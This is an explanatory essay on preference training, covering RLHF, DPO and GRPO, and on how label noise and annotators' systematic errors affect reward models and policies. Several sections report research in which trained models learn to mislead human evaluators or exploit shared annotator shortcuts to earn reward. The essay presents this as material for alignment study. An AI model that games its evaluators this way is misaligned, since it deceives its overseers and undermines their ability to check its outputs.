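# Does preference training still tolerate bad labels when annotators cannot judge the task?

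## Preference training, label noise and the limits of annotators

Preference training is a family of methods that train an AI model, usually a language model, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A developer shows a person two answers to the same request and records which one the person judges better. Each record is a preference label, and whoever supplies it (a person or, in some set-ups, another AI model) is an annotator. Training on tens of thousands of these labels makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer annotators chose.

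Preference training works even though many preference labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found little damage until they had reversed 30–40% of the labels at random. It is less clear whether this tolerance holds when annotators cannot judge the task, because their mistakes may then no longer be random.

Suppose an annotator has ten minutes to choose between two programs for the same problem. She reads both and tests them on a few small inputs, and both give the right output. One of them fails on large inputs, but she cannot tell which. She has to choose, so she picks the one with tidier comments, and her label looks the same as one from an annotator who found the bug.

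Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran a similar experiment, but with single programs instead of pairs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark's own suite averages 34 per problem. They got 31.3% of their verdicts wrong, which is still better than chance. A comparison is beyond annotators' competence when they pick the truly better output no more often than chance, given their knowledge, time and tools.

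### From choices to a trained model

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate demonstrations written by contractors. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine sampled outputs. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. In other projects, annotators usually see two outputs and choose one.

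The next step turns choices into scores, with the help of the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every output has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. So the formula already allows for some labels that favour the worse output, and for more of them when the two outputs are close in quality.

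The hidden scores have to come from somewhere, and developers estimate them with a reward model: a language model whose last layer they have replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. They fit it by minimising, on average over all pairs,

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts a score difference into a probability. "Winner" means whichever output the annotator picked. If she picked the broken program, the same expression raises the broken program's score, and it pushes harder the more firmly the reward model had ranked the pair the other way.

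From here on the reward model stands in for the annotator. The model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, answers fresh prompts; the reward model scores the answers; an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. No person labels these answers, so the policy can drift into kinds of text that no annotator ever compared and where the scores mean little. To hold it back, developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, maximised

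r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that model. The penalty helps prevent the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs near those the reward model was trained on. It can be small. At β = 0.05, the value in their main runs, making a summary a hundred times likelier than before reduces the reward by 0.23 points. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training so hard against an imperfect score that the score rises while true quality falls.

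Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The best possible policy under the penalised objective has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt. Solving for r gives β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a term that is the same for both outputs in a pair, and that term drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

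−log σ(β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reinforcement learning loop, but it depends just as heavily on the labels. It trains the policy on them without a separate reward model, so a wrong label pushes the policy directly towards the worse output.

### How often annotators agree

Without an answer key, nobody can count wrong labels, so developers report how often two people give the same pair the same label. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators and gave them regular feedback, and Ouyang and colleagues screened theirs with a test. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues built Anthropic's dialogue dataset with crowdworkers. They selected the crowdworkers by their writing and largely let them interpret "helpful" for themselves.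 *Safe RLHF* (2023) also relied on crowdworkers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each pair of research reports. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with hired members of the public on 209 pairs.

| Source | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% |
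| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate annotators who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall judgement | 61.65% |
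| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts with each other | 71.4% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained annotators with the public, ties allowed | 70% |

These agreement rates are well above the 50% expected from random answers to a two-way choice, but far below full agreement. In the last row, the two groups gave opposite judgements on only 4.5% of pairs; in the other mismatches, one group called a tie.

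Agreement between annotators is a measure of error only if we already know how their errors are related, which is in doubt on hard tasks. Suppose each pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently, each with the same flip rate e (the probability that a label is the reverse of the correct one). They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73% then fits a flip rate of about 16% or 84% equally well, since the expression has the same value for e and 1 − e. If the errors are not independent, the calculation fails. For example, two annotators who always miss the same bugs agree 100% of the time.

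Published agreement figures also depend on which labels and comparisons developers discard. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for some 40,000 comparisons, many of them labelled by specialists. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. But they collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed widely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual labels from two other datasets and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators were also recruited differently, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

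Two experts and two crowdworkers labelled every pair in MultiPref. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but on 9.2% of these the two groups chose opposite winners. If such a pair has a right answer, one group was unanimously wrong, and the error could not be detected from that group's labels alone. Jha got the same ranking of six AI models from either group's labels. Reward models learn from individual labels, however, and Jha expects the reversals to matter there but did not test this.

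### Error, ambiguity and taste

Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Zhang and colleagues found clear disagreements in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, then read samples of them to identify the causes, often finding several for one pair. Of the disagreements they sorted, 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 involved different tastes in length, and about a fifth involved unclear requests. Only 14% and 24% involved errors in the outputs. These figures exclude mistakes that every annotator makes, because such mistakes produce no disagreement.

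Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. When *Safe RLHF* asked crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Other disagreement comes from oversights. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. This suggests oversights more than settled differences, although discussion can also produce agreement by persuasion. Taste accounts for some disagreement too. Among the experts on research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. But even taste may be less stable than it seems. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs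 they had rated.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *How Humans Help LLMs*, arguing that preference data typically has no true label because annotators may legitimately want different things. That seems right for the tone of a letter or the ending of a story, where it makes little sense to ask whether training tolerates bad labels. The question has a clear meaning when one output is better regardless of who judges it, for example because one program handles large inputs and the other crashes, or because one answer cites a real study and the other cites a study that does not exist.

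### Random, systematic and exploitable error

A labeling error is random if its probability does not depend on the content of the task or the outputs. Liu and colleagues model random error as a lapse of attention in which the annotator chooses by coin toss. An annotator who does this on 30% of pairs and is right on the rest will reverse 15% of the labels, and these errors will be spread evenly regardless of how long an answer is or whether a program works.

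Systematic errors recur because they follow from some property of the task or output, such as length, confidence or difficulty. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking from them, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A broken link looks like evidence to anyone who does not click on it, so other annotators who don't check will probably make the same mistake.

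A model can exploit an annotator's error if the error is systematic, favours bad outputs, and is one the model can learn to trigger. The students' reliance on a few simple tests met all three conditions. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by training a model with a reward for any program that passed the two simplest tests. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' false positive rate (the share of wrong programs they approved) rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to chance, although they had the same ten minutes and wrote slightly more tests.

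### Producing an answer and checking one

Annotators who cannot produce an answer may still be able to check one, and the labels are threatened only when they cannot check. Preference training has always relied on this difference. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The extreme case is a machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language so that a small program can test every step against the rules of logic. Someone who could never have found the proof can still grade it safely, provided they can confirm that the stated theorem is the one they wanted.

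Most work has no such checker, so what an annotator can check depends on the working conditions. A student with ten minutes approves broken programs that the benchmark's full test suite catches. With that suite, the student could judge comparisons that were previously too difficult. Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet but barred them from using language models, and such rules help determine which comparisons annotators can judge. They also observe that automatic rewards work well in mathematics, logic and competitive programming, but that developers still need human feedback where nobody can easily verify an answer. Annotators can therefore still give good labels when a model outperforms them. Their labels go bad when they can neither judge the output nor use a verifier, an automatic checker that gives the reward in a person's place. One example would be a long research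 report whose main conclusion rests on a subtle misreading of one source.

### Four conditions for tolerance

Researchers disagree about what the current success of preference training implies for systems more capable than their overseers. Much of the disagreement is about whether four conditions, which ordinary tasks may meet without anyone noticing, still hold on tasks that annotators cannot judge.

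1. Are the errors independent? Extra labels correct a mistake only if the next annotator is not bound to repeat it.
2. Is a label more likely right than wrong on each single comparison? This is the majority condition. An average of 73% over a whole dataset can conceal a group of comparisons on which most annotators choose the worse output.
3. Does the model avoid learning the error pattern? A reward model that fits the labels well may pick up the annotators' fondness for links along with their sense of what is helpful.
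4. Is optimisation unable to profit from the pattern? A slight bias towards links does little harm in a fixed set of answers, but a policy that earns reward for links can put one in every answer it writes.

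## Why independent labelling errors cancel out

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two programs, one of which crashes on large inputs. All of them know which one crashes, but each has a 30% chance of clicking the wrong button. About 700 labels will favour the working program and 300 the broken one. In training, the 300 wrong labels roughly cancel 300 of the right ones, and the other 400 still train the reward model to prefer the working program, though the evidence is weaker than it would be without the misclicks.

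Developers rarely collect 1,000 labels on one pair, and they do not have to, because a reward model scores every output with the same parameters. A wrong label on one pair can therefore cancel a right label on a similar pair. This works only if the misclicks have nothing in common. If annotators misclicked mainly on long programs, the reward model would learn a pattern related to length from the wrong labels.

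### What flipping does to a preference

Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B, and let e be the flip rate, the same for every pair. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, which has probability (1 − e)p, or she preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). Together:

observed preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

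Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Flipping each label with probability e multiplies the preferred output's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e. If 80% of annotators prefer A and 30% of labels flip, 62% of the labels still favour A. The better output stays ahead for any flip rate below one half. At one half, every comparison looks like a tie, and above that the labels favour the worse output.

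Label flips preserve the order of the scores but distort the gaps between them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, log[p/(1 − p)]. At a 30% flip rate, a true gap of one point shrinks to 0.37 and a gap of three points to 0.76. No gap can look larger than 0.85 points, because even a unanimous preference shows up as 70%. The shrunken gaps are also no longer additive. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the flipped labels imply gaps of 0.37 for each pair but only 0.63 between A and C, so no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three.

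Because flipped labels shrink the gaps, a policy trained on them will stay closer to its starting model unless the developer lowers β, the strength of the KL penalty. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). Shrinking the gap from 3 to 0.76 therefore has the same effect on that pair as making the penalty about four times stronger.

### How many more labels it takes

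Flipping each label with probability e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, but it hardly changes how much the share of labels favouring A varies by chance. Near an even split, that share has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n) for n labels, which is 5 percentage points for 100 labels and half a point for 10,000. Chance variation therefore grows relative to the lead as 1/(1 − 2e). Because chance variation falls only with the square root of n, the number of labels needed for the same reliability grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

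| Flip rate | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 times |

For the pair on which 80% of annotators prefer A, A's expected share with no flips is 30 points above an even split. With 100 labels, chance variation is about 4 points, so the majority is practically certain to favour A. At a 45% flip rate, A's expected share falls to 53%. That 3-point margin is smaller than the chance variation, and the majority of 100 labels will favour B about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 labels, chance variation shrinks to a sixth of the margin.

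Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that the same factor limits the damage in direct preference optimisation. They compared the average reward of the trained policy with that of the best possible policy and showed that the shortfall is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Squaring the first factor gives the extra labels again.

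The guarantee covers a version of DPO whose loss corrects for the flip rate, which the developer must already know. The policy must be log-linear, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model. The starting model's outputs must also be varied enough to reveal the effect of every parameter. For full neural networks, the bound on the parameters contains a term that does not vanish however many labels the developer collects. So the theorem supports the arithmetic above, but it does not predict results for a large model trained in the usual way.

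Chowdhury and colleagues also tested a fixed number of labels, training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. They treated a sentiment classifier's judgments as correct and flipped 40% of the labels. By the table above, those 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 400 clean ones. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels, and training through a separate reward model reached 0.78. DPO with the corrected loss reached 0.99. Random errors can therefore noticeably harm standard methods even when the error rate is well below one half.

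### Early evidence from images and reward models

Researchers had seen this kind of tolerance in image classifiers years before InstructGPT. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of images with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still classified over 90% of test images correctly with 100 random labels for every clean one. Only about 11 in 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks exceeded 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On the much larger ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses over 70% of the time.

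They explained this by how gradients combine within a batch of training examples. Gradients from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches helped, as this explanation implies. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, label noise no longer reduced accuracy.

The amount of data needed also fits the square law. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The share of clean labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of 4.6, so the square law predicts an increase of about 21 times.

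Real annotators make some mistakes more often than others, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise. Using MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, they concentrated the false labels on the digits a network most often confuses with the true digit, the digits it least often confuses with the true digit, or digits chosen at random. Accuracy stayed close to that under evenly spread noise until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the true one, and then it fell.

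That threshold is easier to cross in preference training. When errors are spread evenly across a digit's nine wrong labels, the right label can be the most common with little more than a tenth of the total. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so the right answer needs more than half. Rolnick and colleagues also made the false labels in these experiments depend only on which digit an image showed, not on the style of handwriting.

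The 30–40% threshold that Shen and colleagues reported for preference labels comes from reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on four public datasets. The detailed results show slightly less tolerance than that threshold suggests. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset.

The gaps also shrank as the flip rate rose, with the predicted chance that the better output would win moving towards 50% across all models and datasets. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, because it measures only whether the better output has the higher score. A reward model that gives the better output a 51% chance of winning is as accurate as one that gives it 99%, although the two would affect a policy's training very differently.

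Two features of the datasets help explain the results. First, they seem to have held more labels than the reward models needed. On a general test of reward models, about a tenth of a dataset was often enough, which leaves room for a 6.25-fold increase in the labels needed. Second, the labels already contained human errors before anyone flipped them. The worst result, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where researchers and crowdworkers had agreed only about 63% of the time. If both groups erred independently at the same rate, that agreement implies a flip rate of about 25%. Adding 30% random flips would then cut the lead of correct labels over wrong ones from 0.5 to 0.2, for a combined flip rate of 40%. The experiment may thus have come closer to the 50% limit than the number of added flips suggests.

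### Automatic checkers obey the same rule

The argument carries over to training in which a verifier scores each answer as right or wrong. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to each problem. It then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the verifier rewards correct answers at a true positive rate TPR and wrong answers at a false positive rate FPR. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in a survey of 58 studies, the average reward is then

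FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This has the same form as the preference formula, with TPR − FPR in place of 1 − 2e. If both kinds of error have the same rate e, the two factors are equal. Comparing answers with the group average removes the constant, so only the difference J = TPR − FPR is left to guide learning.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over the course of training. In the simplest case, the policy gives either a right or a wrong answer, and the share w of wrong answers changes as

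dw/dt = −η (J/s) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out; at zero, training has no direction; below zero, wrong answers take over. By their estimate, a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The cost is only twofold, where the square law would give fourfold, because the equation describes average movement and leaves out chance variation between samples.

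To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the unit tests for each program and then flipped the verdicts at random. The model began by solving about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. These were its scores after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs:

| Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved at first attempt |
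|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the equation predicts. But J does not capture everything, since false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The s term in the equation may explain why. Seven-eighths of the programs were wrong at the start, and a verifier that passes 70% of wrong programs then produces far more variable rewards than one that passes none. According to the equation, learning with the first verifier should start at less than half the speed. The near-total loss at J = −0.1 also looks too large for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that as the model got worse, it wrote answers that exceeded the length limit and earned zero reward even when they might have been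 correct, which lowered J further.

### Tolerance at a 40% flip rate

The highest reported tolerance for a language model comes from mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every correct answer to those questions received no reward and every wrong answer received full reward. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without flips. The errors were identical within a question but independent between questions, so the 60% of questions with correct rewards could still outweigh the rest.

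Cancellation is probably only part of the explanation. In another run, Lv and colleagues did not check answers. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that", and penalized repetition. The model peaked at 70.21%, before its answers grew long enough to hit the length limit. Most of the climb from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that the rewards mainly drew this ability out.

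If so, the tolerance should depend on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found this with spurious rewards, which do not track correctness. These rewards did not meaningfully improve Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, or either of the two models tested on hard logic problems. MATH-500 may also overstate Qwen models' ability. Wu and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the Qwen model had seen the problems in pretraining.

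Lv and colleagues then tested open-ended requests, where a reward model replaced the answer key. They compared reward models that picked the better answer 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%. The variance of the reward models' scores also fell with their accuracy, from 0.19 to 0.12 to 0.07. This resembles the shrinking gaps described above, and Lv and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the wrong rankings. The errors came from undertrained reward models, so they were probably not random either.

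### Damage from purely random errors

At a flip rate of 50%, J = 0 and the labels carry no information about the correct preference, so training should fail. Lv and colleagues say that training collapsed at this rate, and Gupta and Joshi describe the same result as a failure to learn.

Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions. J was still 0.4, so the model should still have learned, but more slowly. They attribute the collapse to weak reasoning, since this model did poorly even with perfect rewards. Weak reasoning may help predict which models will fail, but it does not explain why a weak signal in the right direction would destroy abilities the model already had. Size alone is not the reason, since Qwen-2.5-3B is less than half as large and tolerated 40% flipped rewards.

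Random errors can also lower the final score of a model that does learn. Rad and colleagues assume unlimited training and no KL penalty when they claim that noise changes only the speed of learning. Their noisy runs were still behind when training ended after two passes, and they leave open whether those runs would have caught up. Their equations predict that with a KL penalty, the noisy runs would never catch up. Training then stops where the reward and the KL penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the starting model.

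Losses varied widely in other experiments with limited training. In *VIMPO* (2026), flipping 25% of rewards reduced the accuracy of both training methods tested. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

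The effect of flips also depends on whether they fall on individual answers or whole groups of answers. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to do little harm. In a later experiment, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the reverse. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and all eight rewards flip, the rewards remain equal and the model learns nothing from that group. If only one flips, training favours that wrong answer over the other seven.

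All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The cancellation argument is mathematical and does not depend on the model, but figures such as the four-point drop from flipping 40% of labels may not hold for other models.

The flipping experiments also held several things fixed that would vary with real annotators on hard tasks:

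- A random number generator chose which labels or rewards to flip. Apart from the structured noise on MNIST, nothing about the task or the output made an error more likely.
- The flip rate was the same for easy and hard items, and it did not change during training. When researchers set it below 50%, it was below 50% on every comparison.
- The policy could not raise its chance of a favourable error by writing differently.
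- The tasks had known answers: the digit in an image, the solution to a maths problem, the result of a unit test or the verdict of a sentiment classifier. Shen and colleagues are the exception, since they added flips to human labels whose own error rate nobody knew.

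## When most annotators get the same comparison wrong

The flipping experiments applied one flip rate to every comparison. Real annotators rarely misjudge which of two summaries is in the right language, but they may often misjudge which of two programs handles large inputs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each comparison x its own flip rate, e(x). The preferred output's lead is still multiplied by 1 − 2e(x), but this factor now varies between comparisons. Where e(x) is above one half, the factor is negative, and with enough labels the majority will favour the output that annotators would reject if they made no mistakes, however accurate the labels on other comparisons are. The majority condition therefore has to hold on each comparison, and the average flip rate over the dataset cannot show whether it does.

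### A tolerable average error

Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 70% of the time on the remaining tenth. The average error is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%

This overall error rate is below the 30–40% of random flips that did little damage in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, but on the hard tenth, 70% of the labels favour the worse output. Given unlimited labels and enough capacity to tell hard pairs from easy ones, a reward model will learn to favour the worse output on the hard pairs. If careful annotators would always choose the better output, Bradley–Terry scores will put it 1.39 points ahead on the easy pairs and 0.85 points behind on the hard ones. With fewer labels, the reward model might do better on the hard pairs, because what it learned from easy pairs might carry over. In that case, extra labels on the hard pairs would make it worse.

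Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. Here, that test would lead them to choose a reward model that has learned the annotators' mistakes. A reward model that picks the better output on every pair will match 80% of the held-back labels on easy pairs and 30% on hard ones, or 75% overall. One that always sides with the majority of annotators will match 79% overall, even though it picks the worse output on all the hard pairs, which are a tenth of the total.

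### Voting and Condorcet's theorem

Collecting several labels per pair and keeping the majority does not solve the problem. If five annotators decide independently and each is right 80% of the time, at least three of them are right with probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 94%

If each is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 16%. Voting therefore cleans up the easy pairs and makes the hard ones worse:

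| Independent labels per pair | Wrong majority on easy pairs | Wrong majority on hard pairs | Wrong majority overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 84% | 14% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 98% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The last column improves as the developer buys more labels, so the money seems well spent.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters decide independently and each has the same chance p of being right, adding voters moves the majority's chance of being right towards 1 when p is above one half, and towards 0 when p is below it. To see why, suppose two voters join an odd-sized panel. They can change the result only if a single vote decided it. They correct a wrong result if the deciding vote was wrong and both newcomers are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right result with probability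 p(1 − p)². At p = 0.8, they are four times as likely to correct the result as to spoil it. At p = 0.3, they are more than twice as likely to spoil it as to correct it.

The theorem also assumes that annotators make their errors independently. Suppose all five learned to check programs from the same guide and run the same two small tests. They would then all vote the same way, and the majority would be right only as often as a single annotator. On easy pairs, that is 80% of the time, instead of the 94% expected from independent votes.

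Most panels fall somewhere between copies and full independence. A formula from survey statistics converts k voters into an effective number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. The k votes count as k independent votes when φ = 0 and as one vote when φ = 1. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so at φ = 0.25 a thousand annotators count as no more than four independent ones. Correlation limits how much voting can improve on one annotator, but voting does worse than one annotator when most annotators are wrong, as on the hard pairs above.

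### Guesses, quirks and shared shortcuts

An annotator who cannot judge a comparison still has to choose, and the harm depends on how she chooses. If she guesses, the flip rate is 50% and her labels carry no information. The developer has wasted money on them, and they add some random noise. But her errors follow no pattern, so they do not teach the reward model any particular falsehood.

Annotators may instead make mistakes for individual reasons. One distrusts recursive functions, another misreads a variable name and a third likes the library he uses at work. Each may repeat the same mistake many times, but the reasons differ from one annotator to the next. On a given pair, quirks unrelated to quality favour the worse output about as often as the better one, and any real knowledge among the annotators makes correct labels more likely. Quirks therefore move the share of correct labels towards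 50%, but usually not below it. The exception is a dataset in which one person supplies most of the labels, because her quirks then become its systematic errors.

Most annotators will choose the worse output only if something draws them all to it, such as a shared shortcut. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of seeing which program is better, and otherwise picks the one with tidier comments. Every label is right when the better program is also the tidier one, but when the worse program is tidier, 70% of labels are wrong, the same error rate as in the hard tenth.

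The shortcut may still be sensible. If tidier programs are better in 70% of the pairs that are hard to judge, annotators who use the shortcut will label 79% of these pairs correctly, almost as many as on the easy pairs. Annotators who guess at random when unsure will get only 65%. But because they are right 65% of the time on every pair, their majority vote will be right on all of them, given enough labels. The majority vote of the shortcut users will still be wrong on the 30% of pairs where the tidier program is worse. A developer who pays annotators for average accuracy would therefore encourage the shortcut, even though it does more damage in training than random guessing.

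The reward model can also learn the shortcut that annotators share. The wrong labels all favour the same visible property, such as length, a confident tone or tidy comments, and the model can detect that property more easily than a hidden bug.

### Why agreement does not reveal the problem

Annotators who share a shortcut also agree with each other. When the worse of two programs is tidier and 30% of annotators can tell it is worse despite its comments, two annotators give the same label 58% of the time. If only 5% can tell, two annotators agree about 90% of the time, and nearly all of their shared labels are wrong. Once fewer than half of the annotators can identify the better program, agreement rises as that share falls. A developer who discards pairs with low agreement may therefore remove pairs that a few annotators judged correctly and keep pairs that almost all of them got wrong.

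Even without a shortcut, uneven difficulty makes labels look more accurate than they are. In the example where annotators mislabel easy pairs 20% of the time and hard pairs 70% of the time, two independent annotators agree on 68% of the easy pairs and 58% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. A developer who assumed that all pairs had the same error rate, below one half, would estimate from the overall agreement that about 21% of labels are wrong, when 25% are.

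Finding the error takes an answer key or a better-informed judge, as when Jha set experts' labels beside those of crowdworkers.

### Telling mistakes from values

A complete record of every choice an annotator would ever make would not identify her mistakes either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two components. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns what she wants into behaviour, and includes all her skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour:

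π = p(R)

The observed behaviour can't rule out any reward function R, because for any R, some planner produces that behaviour. One example is a planner that always outputs the observed policy π, whatever R is.

When an annotator cannot find the bug and picks the program with tidier comments, her labels fit more than one explanation. She may want working programs and mistake tidiness for a sign of quality, or she may want tidy comments and be good at recognising them. Her labels even fit the absurd explanation that she wants messy, broken programs and always picks the opposite of what she wants.

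A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and find that this does not help. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

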